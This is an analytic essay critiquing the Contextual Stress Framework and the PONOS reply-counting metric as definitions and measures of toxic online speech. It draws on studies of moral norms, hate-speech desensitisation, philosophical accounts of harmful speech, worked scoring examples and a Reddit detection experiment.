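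A player who has to follow a script isn't being rude, so exclusion seems to hurt people even when they know that nobody has broken a norm. The participants might have felt snubbed in spite of what they knew, though. Berezin and colleagues could also say that a scripted exclusion is not toxic, because their definition requires a perceived violation. That would be a sensible classification, but it leaves them without evidence that the violation causes the pain in ordinary cases, where someone is both left out and treated rudely.

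### Broken rules that harm nobody

Many breaches of etiquette bother people without setting back anyone's interests. For example, a guest who starts eating before the host sits down may irritate the whole table. The stress requirement excludes most cases like this because the irritation is slight. It doesn't exclude satire and protest, which often break norms to make people uncomfortable.

In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommended that poor Irish families sell their babies to the rich as food. The proposal violates one of the most serious norms, and a reader who missed the irony would be horrified. A landlord who understood it might also be distressed, because Swift was accusing landlords of having already devoured the children's parents. If he thought it improper to attack his class in this way, the pamphlet would be toxic for him under the Contextual Stress Framework (CSF),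 the current form of the norm-violation definition, even though his distress would come from a fair accusation.

In February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for coffee. They asked politely, but the request broke a local norm and upset many white people. Protesters like these often intend to cause stress. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King defended "constructive, nonviolent tension" as a way to force a community to confront an issue it had refused to discuss.

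By Feinberg's account of harm, the request for coffee didn't harm the white customers who objected, because it didn't wrongfully set back their interests. The norm harmed the students. Berezin and colleagues ask for special care with satire, activism and whistleblowing, and they leave decisions about removal to moderators, which may protect a protester's post from deletion. But they also present their score as an estimate of harm, and in this case a high score would reflect the distress of people defending a harmful rule.

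### Moral and conventional rules

Counting only moral norms might exclude harmless violations. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) that even young children distinguish moral rules, such as a rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as a rule that pupils must call teachers by their surname. To test this, researchers describe a breach to a child and ask how bad it is, why it is wrong, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule, if the teacher allowed it, or at another school.

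In a 1981 study, Judith Smetana asked preschool children, some of them not yet three, whether certain acts would be wrong if there were no rule against them. They tended to say that hitting would still be wrong but that sitting in the wrong place would be fine. Older children in similar studies explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, and that breaking a convention is wrong because there is a rule against it.

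This counts against the claim that speech causes stress by breaking norms. If children are right about hitting, the rule against it exists because hitting does harm, and calling someone worthless seems more like hitting than like sitting in the wrong place. An act is wrong because of the rule only when it breaches a convention, and most such breaches do little harm, so the claim would best fit the speech that moderators have least reason to worry about.

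Later studies found that adults don't separate the two kinds of rule so neatly. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag or a family eating its dead dog. Many participants, especially poorer ones, thought that the acts were wrong everywhere and that someone should stop them. Shaun Nichols (2002) described a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. People judged this breach of etiquette more like a moral violation than like an ordinary case of bad manners, and Nichols attributed the difference to disgust.

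People can also treat harm as a matter of convention. In a 2007 study by Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues, participants were more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when the practice was common and legal, than if it happened now. Turiel's defenders reply that participants may imagine victims or excuses that the researchers didn't mention. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) found some support for the claim about victims. People saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, and did so more when they had to answer quickly.

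That finding matters for anyone who asks readers whether a comment is harmful, because some readers may disapprove of the comment first and infer the harm from their disapproval. Readers in a devout community could then rate an atheist's polite argument as very harmful even if it hurt nobody.

The challenges weaken the idea that every rule is either moral or conventional and that people always treat the two differently. They don't overturn the finding that young children object to hitting whether or not a rule forbids it. They also suggest that norms play a modest part in distress, since disgust and custom can make a harmless act feel like a serious wrong.

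### When people stop minding

Harm can also increase as fewer people perceive a violation. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two surveys and an experiment in Poland. Among 1,007 adults, people who often encountered hate speech found it less offensive and were more prejudiced against the groups it targets. Participants rated how offensive hateful statements were from 1 to 7, according to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*. A survey of 682 adolescents had similar results. Those who saw more hate speech about refugees were also more supportive of radical anti-immigrant policies, according to International Business Times.

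Surveys can't show whether prejudice or exposure to hate speech came first, since prejudiced people may seek out hateful forums. To address this, the experiment had 76 university students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge the design. Half of the students saw pages with hateful comments, and afterwards they found hate speech less offensive and were more prejudiced against its targets than the other half. The sample was small, but the result fits the surveys.

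Soral and colleagues also checked whether hate speech increased prejudice by weakening people's sensitivity to social norms, but it didn't seem to. ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary by a society of aggression researchers, describes the rejected explanation as a feeling of "normlessness". People who had seen a lot of hate speech found the comments less offensive, but they had apparently not concluded that society has no rules. However, measuring a general feeling of normlessness wouldn't show whether someone thought the particular rule against insulting refugees had lapsed.

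This is a serious problem for a definition that depends on the audience's reaction. Suppose a new member of a forum reads a comment calling refugees parasites and, on scales from 0 to 1, rates the violation at 0.8 and their own stress at 0.7. If researchers multiply the two, one of the methods Berezin and colleagues suggest, the comment scores 0.56. A year later, after reading hundreds of similar comments, the member rates the same violation at 0.4 and their stress at 0.2. The score is now 0.08, a seventh of what it was, even though the member has become more prejudiced. The numbers are invented, but desensitisation would lower both ratings in this way.

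Finding a comment less offensive isn't quite the same as feeling less stress. *Desensitization to hate speech* (2023) describes an experiment with 56 people, whose hearts slowed after they read hateful comments, but not if they had already read other hateful comments. The bodily reaction therefore seems to fade too. But the heart usually slows briefly when people pay attention to something unpleasant, whereas stress tends to speed it up. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop reacting than that they were stressed to begin with.

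Desensitisation may affect more than attitudes to the targeted group. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, participants read hate speech for about 15 minutes and then considered people in pain. A brain region involved in understanding other minds responded less than it did in people who hadn't read hate speech, whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab. This change in brain activity doesn't establish that anyone treated others worse.

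The broadest evidence comes from *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 55 studies. In eight experimental comparisons, exposure worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by about 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Two experiments found a large increase in depressive symptoms, of about 1.1 standard deviations, but two are too few to settle how much exposure contributes to depression. Exposure did not reliably produce negative emotions about the hateful content itself, and Madriaza and colleagues suggest that this may be why many people think hate speech is harmless and see no need to regulate it. The review gives little support to the idea that conscious outrage is a reliable sign of harm.

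Berezin and colleagues could answer that the score is counting the wrong people's reactions. The CSF lets researchers give more weight to vulnerable or directly targeted readers, and refugees may still find the comments distressing long after other members have stopped noticing them. Giving refugees' reactions more weight would make the score more useful on a forum that they read. But suppose a landlord spends a year on the forum and then, partly because of the comments, refuses to rent a flat to a Syrian family. The family has lost a home, but they never saw the comments, so they perceived no violation in them and felt no stress from reading them.

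Reclaimed slurs may cause a similar problem without any hostile speaker. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, reports that hearing reclaimed homophobic statements desensitised some heterosexual listeners. Norms usually allow members of the targeted group to use such words among themselves, so the speakers broke no norm and may well have been joking with friends. If the finding holds up, even permitted and friendly speech can contribute to harm. This is another reason to doubt that harm always comes from breaking a norm, though it isn't a good reason to call the joke toxic.

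### Speech that makes rules

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan almost reverses the causal claim. In *Just Words* (2019) and earlier papers, she argues that some speech is harmful because of the norms it creates. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. In any activity with norms, each move changes what participants may do next. When a chess player moves a bishop, for example, some of the opponent's moves become legal and others become illegal.
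2. Conversation is an activity with norms, and so are wider social practices such as sexism.
3. A sexist remark is a move in the conversation and also in the practice of sexism.
4. The remark can therefore make it permissible, at that place and time, to treat women as inferior.
5. If people follow the new norm and harm someone by doing so, the remark was part of the harm itself and didn't merely cause it.

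One of McGowan's examples is a man who describes a date to a male colleague in crude and degrading terms, and the colleague happily joins in. The speaker doesn't need to be a manager or intend to change the rules. A woman who walks in later is in a place where it has become acceptable to demean her, even if she never learns what he said.

Berezin and colleagues could say that the remark also violates a norm of equality, and in most workplaces it does. But under the CSF somebody has to perceive the violation. If McGowan is right, the remark establishes a new norm when the people present accept it, which is also when the score will be lowest. A colleague who says "don't talk like that" would raise the score, because he perceives a violation, and might also prevent the new norm from taking hold.

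One remark probably can't change what is permissible in most cases, since listeners may ignore it or think less of the speaker. It is more plausible that repeated remarks can. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed Polish adults twice, with 1,060 people in the first round, and found that social media use predicted acceptance of anti-Muslim hate speech as normal. This is the kind of change McGowan describes, but the survey measured general media habits and can't show that any particular remark changed a norm.

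Lynne Tirrell applies a related idea to the Rwandan genocide of 1994 in "Genocidal Language Games" (2012). Before and during the killing, Hutu extremists called Tutsi people *inyenzi* (cockroaches) and *inzoka* (snakes). Rwandan boys learned to kill snakes, often with a machete, and took pride in being trusted to do it. Calling a neighbour a snake connected him with killing snakes, which people already considered acceptable and even brave. Tirrell argues that such words help to make violence permissible, as well as expressing hatred.

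The words terrified many Tutsi listeners, so under the CSF they were highly toxic for that audience. They were not toxic at all for Hutu listeners who accepted the usage, yet the words prepared those listeners to kill. A score based on the Hutu audience's reactions would have missed the danger.

David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure the effect of radio propaganda during the Rwandan genocide by comparing villages that could receive the main extremist station with villages that couldn't, mostly because hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of participation in the violence to the station's broadcasts. Rwanda was an extreme case. Madriaza and colleagues found no general increase in support for political violence after exposure to hate, and no direct effect on hate crime.

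In the 2017 essay "Toxic Speech", Tirrell takes the word "toxic" literally. Some poisons kill in a single dose, while others, such as lead, accumulate from doses too small to notice. If hateful speech often works like lead, measuring the stress from each message would miss the harm that builds up over many messages. Developers would also need to know how many such messages people receive, and for how long.

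### Dignity, and wrongs without effects

Jeremy Waldron compares hate speech to a slow-acting poison. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he defines dignity as a person's basic status as a member of society in good standing, entitled to the same treatment as everyone else. People need some assurance of this status to go to work or send their children to school without worrying about how others will treat them. Waldron imagines a Muslim father walking with his children past signs with instructions not to serve Muslims or let them in. The signs undermine his assurance, and other bigots learn from them that they aren't alone.

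Waldron distinguishes this harm from offence. The signs may distress the father, but they harm him by taking away some of his assurance, and they would do that even if he were unusually calm. A community could also get so used to the signs that they stopped causing much stress. On Waldron's view that would indicate serious damage, but a measure based on stress would record an improvement.

Norms still matter to Waldron, because a person's standing depends partly on what others think they owe that person. But the signs do their damage by threatening to replace a norm of equal treatment, not by upsetting people who notice a breach. Robert Mark Simpson (2013) objects that Waldron doesn't establish that hate speech lowers people's standing rather than reflecting existing inequalities. The studies of prejudice and trust help answer this objection. In two experiments that Madriaza and colleagues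 reviewed, exposure to hate reduced trust between groups, which is close to the loss of assurance Waldron describes.

Some philosophers hold that slurring is wrong even if it has no effects. They imagine two bigots, already as prejudiced as they can be, who use a slur in private. Nobody who could be hurt hears it, and neither bigot becomes any worse. It seems odd to say that they do nothing wrong, particularly since their extreme bigotry would then excuse them. A less prejudiced person who used the same slur in private would be doing something wrong, because that person might become worse.

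On this view, the wrong lies in expressing the attitude. Expressing contempt for a group, in this sense, means both showing it and endorsing it. A patient who tells her therapist that she hates gay people and wants to stop shows the attitude without endorsing it. Contempt based on a stereotype is itself morally defective because it closes a person off from the good qualities of others, an idea that comes from the philosopher Macalester Bell. There is always some moral reason not to express an attitude that is defective in this way. Other reasons can outweigh that one, as when an undercover agent has to use slurs to infiltrate a racist organisation.

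Some people object to bigots using slurs even in private conversation. The good overall effects of a rule against slurs may not explain this objection, because the rule could have an exception for bigots talking in private, and the exception might do no harm. People who still object to the conversation must be objecting to something other than its effects.

Berezin and colleagues don't need to solve this case, because they offer the CSF as a measure of harm and say that it isn't a complete moral theory. A measure of harm can reasonably give the two bigots a score of zero. But the case shows that the score is of limited use to a moderator, who may want to act against a racist group chat because of what its members endorse, before anyone can show that it has hurt somebody.

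### Rude comments and intolerant ones

Studies of political discussion also distinguish broken manners from harm. For "Beyond Incivility" (2022), Patrícia Rossini analysed more than 12,000 Brazilian comments from Facebook and news websites and coded incivility and intolerance separately. Incivility meant rudeness, such as swearing, mockery and personal attacks, so "That's a bloody stupid tax policy" would count as uncivil but not intolerant. Intolerance meant denying people's equal rights or standing, for example through racism or threats. It can be expressed politely, as in "people from that region shouldn't be allowed to vote."

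Incivility was more common where people disagreed and was associated with comments in which people gave reasons for their opinions. People often get rude because they are arguing about something that matters to them. Intolerance was more common where commenters agreed with one another, and in discussions of minorities and civil society.

Rossini's study measured what people wrote, not how it affected readers. The pattern is still awkward for a definition that requires both a perceived violation and stress. People may perceive a violation and feel considerable stress during a heated but useful argument, but may do neither when they read an intolerant comment they agree with. *Hate and harm* (Frischlich, 2023) similarly distinguishes offensive speech, which breaks norms of politeness, from hate speech, which can do severe damage without swear words or any other formal sign of incivility.

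Supporters of the norm-violation definition can reply that intolerance breaks norms too. *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society* distinguishes violations of politeness norms from violations of democratic norms, such as respect for other people's equal rights. On this reading, a polite call to take away someone's vote violates a more important norm. Developers could give democratic norms more weight than manners, so that a swear word in a tax debate would barely count.

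### If "do not harm" is one of the norms

This reply can be extended to most of the difficult cases. Berezin and colleagues explicitly include moral norms as well as norms of interaction, so they don't have to treat cruelty as bad manners. Because they require both a perceived violation and stress, neither a biopsy letter nor a misplaced fork counts as toxic.

Including moral norms can make the explanation circular, though. The most obvious moral norm for speech is that people shouldn't harm one another with it. To decide whether a remark breaks that norm, someone first has to decide whether it is harmful. The remark then harms people because it breaks the norm, and breaks the norm because it harms people.

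Telling a lonely teenager "nobody would miss you if you left" violates the norm against cruelty. The message is cruel because it will make the teenager feel worthless, and that explains the harm without any appeal to a norm.

Berezin and colleagues could avoid the circle by leaving out the rule against harm and counting only more specific norms, such as rules against name-calling or sexual remarks to colleagues. A reader could then recognise a breach without first assessing the damage. But no list can anticipate every way of being cruel, and the message to the teenager contains no name-calling or sexual remark. The definition would miss the veiled abuse that it was supposed to catch better than a word list does.

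They could also point out that the definition refers to *perceived* violations and to stress, which researchers can measure without mentioning norms. A questionnaire can record whether a reader believes a message breaks the rule against harm, and a heart monitor can separately record the reader's stress. So the definition isn't circular as a description of what to measure. It identifies messages that distress people who think someone has been wronged, which a moderator may well want to find.

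Under this defence, the broken norm no longer explains the harm. If the norm is "do not harm", then perceiving a violation amounts to believing that the message is harmful. The claim that toxic speech causes stress by breaking norms becomes the claim that people are stressed by messages they believe to be harmful, which is probably true but doesn't explain what makes the messages harmful. The cases of the landlord and the Rwandan radio audience also become problems again, because people can do harm, or come to accept it, without believing that they have read anything harmful.

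Norms could determine which harms count as wrongs rather than cause the harms, as the word "wrongfully" does in Feinberg's definition. A false rumour harms its victim, and the rule against spreading false rumours shows that the victim has grounds to complain. On this reading, the norm-violation definition would need no theory about where stress comes from, but it would need defensible norms, since a rule against serving Black customers can't make it wrongful for a Black customer to ask for coffee.

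An experiment could still measure how much the broken norm adds to an insult's effect. Researchers could recruit people to post their own photographs on a forum and randomly assign them to a thread that bans harsh criticism or one that openly allows it. Everyone would receive the same harsh comment from the same apparent stranger, in front of the same number of onlookers. If people in both threads were equally stressed, breaking the rule would have added nothing. If those in the permissive thread were much calmer, breaking the rule would account for much of the stress in the other thread, though the researchers would have to check that permission hadn't also made the comment seem less sincere.

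## Turning the definition into a measurement

To find out how much a broken rule adds to an insult, researchers need to measure readers' stress and how serious they think the violation is. Berezin and colleagues have proposed two ways to turn their definition into a measurement. The 2026 CSF includes a formula that combines perceived violations with stress. PONOS, a metric from 2025, more simply counts the negative replies to a post.

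### The CSF formula

The CSF scores *communicative events* rather than messages. An event consists of a message *x*, a context *C* and an audience unit *a*, which Berezin and colleagues write as (*x*, *C*, *a*). The context includes the earlier conversation, the setting and the relationship between the people involved. The audience unit is the reader, subgroup or community whose interpretation researchers want to measure.

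Each event has two ratings between 0 and 1. The perceived violation, ν (the Greek letter nu), is how seriously the audience unit thinks the message breaks a norm. The stress, σ (sigma), is how much stress the audience unit feels. A function *g* combines the two into one score. Researchers can choose the function, but it has to give zero when either rating is zero:

g(0, σ) = 0 and g(ν, 0) = 0

A biopsy letter with ν = 0 and σ = 0.9 and a misplaced fork with ν = 0.3 and σ = 0 therefore both score zero. Averaging the two ratings would break the requirement, because the biopsy letter would score 0.45.

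Multiplying the ratings or taking the smaller one meets the requirement, but the two methods can rank messages differently. Suppose a crude joke has ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, while a sarcastic remark has 0.5 for both. Multiplying gives 0.27 for the joke and 0.25 for the remark, so the joke ranks as slightly more toxic. Taking the minimum gives 0.3 for the joke and 0.5 for the remark, so the remark ranks as much more toxic. The definition requires both a violation and stress, but it gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

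Most messages have more than one kind of reader, so the CSF adds up the scores of all the audience units:

T(x, C) = Σ wₐ · g(νₐ, σₐ)

*T* is the toxicity of the message in its context for the whole audience. The weight *wₐ* determines how much each audience unit's score counts. If the weights add up to 1, *T* is a weighted average and also lies between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a member of a cycling club's forum writes, "Women should stick to the slow group. They only hold everyone up." The researchers divide the audience into three groups: regular members, who are mostly men and have heard such remarks before; the women the post is about; and the moderators. The numbers below are invented.

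| Audience unit | ν | σ | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular members | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Targeted members | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Moderators | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

The moderators see a fairly serious violation but stay calm, since they deal with posts like this every week. If they instead thought the violation was trivial and rated it at 0.2, their score would stay the same with the minimum but fall from 0.14 to 0.04 with the product.

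If each group accounts for a third of the views and every view counts equally, each weight is 1/3, and the product is (0.02 + 0.72 + 0.14) / 3, or about 0.29. If the researchers decide that the women's reactions matter most, they might use weights of 0.2 for regular members, 0.6 for the women and 0.2 for moderators. The product is then 0.004 + 0.432 + 0.028, or about 0.46. On a real forum, though, regular members might make up 90% of readers, women 8% and moderators 2%.

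| Weights | T with the product | T with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure (a third each) | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Favouring targeted members | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| By actual number of readers | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Switching from the product to the minimum raises the score by about 0.08 in each row. Changing the weights matters much more. With the product, the score is nearly six times as high when the weights favour the women as when every reader counts equally. If the forum hid posts scoring 0.5 or more, only one of the six combinations would hide this post. With the product, researchers could get any score from 0.02 to 0.72 by adjusting the weights, without anyone's reaction changing.

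The product also depends on how researchers divide the audience. If they split the women into those who race and those who don't, and give all four groups equal weight, the product rises from 0.29 to 0.40, even if both groups of women react identically. Weighting by the number of readers avoids this problem, but a small minority's distress then barely affects the product.

This complicates Berezin and colleagues' plan to separate measuring toxicity from deciding what to do about it. Before anyone can report *T*, someone has to decide how much a targeted woman's distress should count compared with a regular member's indifference, which is a moral question. Allowing researchers to give extra weight to vulnerable readers is sensible, but two institutions that choose different weights are no longer measuring the same thing.

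They could still share the scores for each group. A platform that sees 0.02 for regular members and 0.72 for women can tell that the post upsets the people it is about and hardly anyone else. A *T* of 0.29 doesn't show this, because a post that mildly annoyed everybody could have the same total. Publishing the group scores and letting each institution apply its own weights would keep the measurement largely separate from the policy, although someone would still have to choose the groups.

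### Reading stress from the body

The formula needs values for ν and σ. For stress, Berezin and colleagues first suggested laboratory tests for hormones such as cortisol, but acknowledged that these might be hard to do on a large scale. Timing would be a problem even in a small study. Cortisol usually peaks 20 minutes or more after a stressful event, and by then someone scrolling through a forum may have read dozens of other comments. Cortisol is also highest soon after waking, so the same comment could register as more stressful at breakfast than at midnight.

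They also listed signals that sensors or cameras can measure in real time, such as heart rate and posture, and cited research that combined such signals to estimate stress with more than 90% accuracy. Even accuracy this high would be much less useful on a forum where stressful comments are rare.

Suppose volunteers wearing sensors read 1,000 comments, 20 of which stress them. If the sensors correctly classify 90% of the stressful comments and 90% of the others, they will flag 18 of the 20 stressful comments and 98 of the 980 others. Only 18 of the 116 flagged comments, about 16%, will be stressful.

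Researchers would then have to convert the signals into a σ between 0 and 1. Because people's bodies differ, one way is to compare each reader with themselves. If a woman's heart beats 70 times a minute at rest and 110 times during a frightening test, and it reaches 78 as she reads a comment, her σ would be (78 − 70) / (110 − 70), or 0.2. But this makes her σ depend on how frightening the test was. With a milder test that raised her heart rate only to 90, her σ for the same comment would be 0.4.

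Even a perfect sensor would supply only σ. Researchers have to ask readers about ν, so they may as well ask about stress too, which is much cheaper than testing saliva. The formula (*r* − 1) / 6 converts a rating *r* on a scale from 1 to 7 into a value from 0 to 1, so a rating of 5 becomes 0.67. However, this gives a 5 twice the value of a 3, and people who answer 5 don't necessarily mean that the violation was twice as serious as one they would rate 3. Multiplying ν by σ relies on the distances between ratings. Taking the minimum relies on them less, but it assumes that a 5 for violation can be compared with a 5 for stress.

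### Counting negative replies

Asking readers about every comment on a large platform would still be expensive, but many comments already have replies. In 2023, Berezin and colleagues suggested using negative replies and other sanctions to detect violations. They also thought replies could reveal which norm someone had broken. A reply such as "Don't post the ending without a warning" shows both that someone objected and what the rule is.

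To do this automatically, they proposed training a language model further on writing from one setting, such as a region, social group or period. The model would find reactions to broken norms in that writing, and researchers would then extract the norms and label them.

In 2025, they turned the idea into a single number. PONOS stands for Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments:

PONOS = negative replies / all replies

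If a post has 20 replies and 9 of them are negative, its PONOS is 9/20, or 0.45. In the experiment, a post counted as toxic if its PONOS was 0.5 or more, so this one would not. With two more negative replies, its PONOS would be 11/22, or 0.5, and it would count as toxic.

In the CSF's terms, PONOS treats each person who replies as an audience unit, scores them 1 if the reply is negative and 0 if it isn't, and weights them all equally. Anyone who reads the post without replying has a weight of zero. PONOS also doesn't distinguish ν from σ, so a reader who calmly points out a broken rule and one who is deeply upset each count as one negative reply.

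A proportion is also unreliable when a post has few replies. With one reply, PONOS can only be 0 or 1, so a single bad-tempered reader can make the post count as toxic. Suppose 30% of a post's potential repliers would respond negatively. If four of them reply, there is a 35% chance that at least two replies will be negative, which puts PONOS at 0.5 or higher and makes the post count as toxic. If 40 reply, the chance of reaching 0.5 is below 1%. Researchers could ignore posts with few replies, but that would exclude most of what people write online.

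### The Reddit experiment

Berezin and colleagues tested the metric on 401,931 posts from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community where people share and discuss screenshots of social media posts, mostly by Black people. It was a good choice because its members' jokes and slang are the kind of language that detectors without context tend to misjudge.

Moderators can't calculate the PONOS of a new post because nobody has replied yet, so a useful detector has to predict it. One model in the experiment did this by simulating the replies a post was likely to get. Another was an ordinary text model that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on data of this kind. They also tried existing toxicity detectors.

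They compared the models using F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of posts a model flags that really are toxic, and *recall* is the share of toxic posts that it flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is more informative than plain accuracy when toxic posts are rare. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of online communities for romance games aimed mainly at women, an LLM with one prompt classified about 97% of the Reddit posts correctly, but most of those posts were harmless. It found only 52% of the toxic posts, and its F1 was 0.60.

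The model that simulated replies reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the fine-tuned text model and 0.33 to 0.35 for most existing detectors.

Berezin and colleagues tested existing detectors on a task the detectors weren't built for. Perspective, for example, wasn't designed to predict whether half the replies on a particular subreddit would be negative. The detectors' low scores therefore show that they are poor at predicting PONOS, which doesn't mean they are poor at finding toxic speech. For comparison, if a fifth of the posts had a PONOS of at least 0.5, a program that called every post toxic would have an F1 of 0.33.

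The study of romance games offers some independent evidence that older detectors struggle within particular communities. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool also scored low in that study, where the correct answers came from people who had labelled the posts themselves. With the best of three prompts, an LLM did much better, reaching an F1 of 0.82 on the Chinese platform Weibo and 0.78 on Reddit. So Berezin and colleagues are probably right that general-purpose detectors misread communities like these, but the LLM did well without counting or simulating any replies.

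The fairer comparison in their experiment is between the model that simulated replies and the fine-tuned text model. The text model's lead over the existing detectors, at least 0.24, presumably comes mostly from training for the task. Simulating replies added another 0.10, which is a real improvement, but smaller changes to a system can have effects of this size. In the study of romance games, the best prompt beat the worst by 0.13 on Weibo and 0.19 on Reddit, with the same posts and labels.

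The advantage nearly disappears on squared error, which is the square of the difference between a model's predicted PONOS and the real one. The best models had average squared errors of 0.042 and 0.043, so both typically missed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

F1 can differ between models with similar squared error, because it depends on which side of the cut-off a prediction falls. Suppose a post's real PONOS is 0.55, and one model predicts 0.51 while another predicts 0.49. Both are nearly right, but only the first classifies the post as toxic. A model can also get a lower F1 because its predictions are less extreme. If half of a certain kind of post have a PONOS of 0.2 and the other half 0.7, the single prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.45, which misses every toxic post. A lower cut-off for that model might close much of the gap in F1.

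The human-labelled test had only 273 replies, so if a program classified 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Berezin and colleagues also kept only four of the eleven annotators. Dropping people who click at random is normal and can make the labels more accurate. But an annotator who often disagrees with the others may be reading a reply the way part of the community would, and there is a particular reason to keep such people when toxicity is defined as depending on the audience.

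If a model predicted PONOS perfectly, that would show only that it could predict replies. To show that it measured toxicity as they define it, Berezin and colleagues would also need evidence that posts with a high PONOS are the ones readers perceive as violations and find stressful.

### Negative replies without toxic posts

The simplest reason to doubt that a high PONOS indicates a norm violation is that people often disagree without violating any norm. If someone claims that a beloved rapper's best album is overrated, most replies may call this nonsense. The post would have a high PONOS even though it broke no rule and everyone enjoyed the argument. Bad news causes a similar problem. When a member writes that their grandmother has died, "this is awful, I'm so sorry" is a kind reply that expresses negative sentiment.

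A hostile reply may also be aimed at someone other than the person who wrote the post. In August 2024, several rappers disparaged players of romance games on Weibo, and toxicity in the players' community rose by about 15%. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* tracked the targets of the toxic posts over the following week. Attacks on identity groups fell from 38% of these posts in the first two days to 32% by the end, while attacks on the games' developers rose from 8% to 20%. Attacks on other players stayed between 27% and 30%. Much of the anger that follows an offence may have little to do with the person who caused it. A program that counts angry replies would attribute all of that anger to the posts they appeared under.

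A reply's sentiment can also be a misleading sign of whether it agrees with the comment it answers. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies in Reddit communities devoted to hate. Replies containing hate speech were the most toxic on average, followed by *counterspeech*, which challenges hateful comments. Counterspeech was about 88% more toxic than replies that were neither. Removing quotations and replacing slurs with neutral words made almost no difference, so counterspeech was not more toxic only because it quoted the slurs it objected to.

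If someone in such a community writes that immigrants are ruining the country, one person may reply with a furious rebuke and another with an even nastier remark about immigrants. Both replies are hostile, but only the first is an objection to the post. Programs that classify replies only by tone could count the second as an objection too.

If members of the group reply by insulting the person who wrote the rebuke, it may have a higher PONOS than the comment it criticised. The metric isn't entirely at fault, because the norm-violation definition can also classify the rebuke as toxic when the audience is the group's members. But a moderator who used PONOS to decide which comments to remove might silence the only person who had objected.

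### Organised pile-ons

People who know that negative replies can get a post removed have a reason to write more of them. Suppose a player answers the rappers on Weibo and gets 12 replies, 3 of them negative, so her post's PONOS is 0.25. If six of the rappers' fans then add insults, it rises to 9/18, which meets the cut-off of 0.5, and her post counts as toxic. If a post has *n* replies and *m* of them are negative, it takes *n* − 2*m* more negative replies to reach the cut-off. One person with several accounts could write that many.

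A poster's friends can also manipulate the number to lower it. If 8 of the 12 replies to a vicious post are negative, five more replies, all cheerful, will lower its PONOS from 0.67 to 0.47.

Replies may also influence one another without any organisation. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that the toxicity of the first reply to a toxic tweet was related to the toxicity of the replies that followed. The researchers suggest that toxicity may be contagious, though an inflammatory topic could also make all the replies more toxic. If the first reply does influence later ones, two equally rude posts could get very different scores depending on who answered first. PONOS treats each reply as an independent judgement, though some people may only be joining in.

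The timing of replies could help moderators recognise a pile-on. Researchers at the University at Albany and Rutgers built a model that gives early warning of hostile bursts in a discussion. Rapid comments with small signs of toxicity were often a better clue than the words themselves, and the model was most accurate when it used both. The researchers recommend judging the whole situation instead of one comment at a time, because replies can build up into something much worse than any one of them.

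However, a moderator can't tell from a sudden flood of angry replies whether the post deserved them. People may respond in the same way to a cruel joke about a disaster and to a woman who criticises a famous rapper. A platform could treat the flood as a warning to slow the discussion and have someone review it, without using the number of replies to judge who was at fault.

The CSF is less vulnerable to pile-ons, as long as the researchers choose whom to ask. If they randomly sample a post's readers, six determined fans can't add themselves to the sample. Some sampled readers may still exaggerate how upset they are, but organizers would have to persuade a large part of the audience to exaggerate in order to skew the result.

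### Harm without a reply

Negative replies can also be missing when a post is plainly hateful. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,000 hateful posts on Gab, a platform where hate is particularly accepted. Likes and approving replies were common, while dislikes and critical replies were rare. A program that correctly recognises approval will give most of these posts a low PONOS. A program that judges only by tone may give them a high PONOS because the approving replies are themselves hateful, so improving its ability to recognise agreement could make it worse at finding hate.

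On other platforms, people may ignore a nasty comment or answer it politely. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* found that only a small number of Twitter conversations had a toxic reply immediately after the first toxic tweet, so a program looking for hostile replies will often find none. This finding doesn't show how many people objected, since a reply like "please don't talk about her like that" is negative but not toxic.

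Toxic posts don't reliably attract more replies either. In the communities for romance games, they drew fewer comments than other posts on Weibo but more on Reddit. If researchers required a minimum number of replies to make PONOS more stable, they could lose a larger share of the toxic posts on Weibo than on Reddit and wrongly conclude that the Weibo community was friendlier.

A post without replies has no PONOS, because the formula would divide by zero. The measure also misses readers who close the page and never come back, the case Perspective's definition was written for, because they leave no reply to count. The people a post hurts most may therefore be missing from the data, like the Wikipedia newcomers who gave up after a toxic comment. If enough of them leave, a forum's average PONOS could fall, because the remaining members are those who don't mind.

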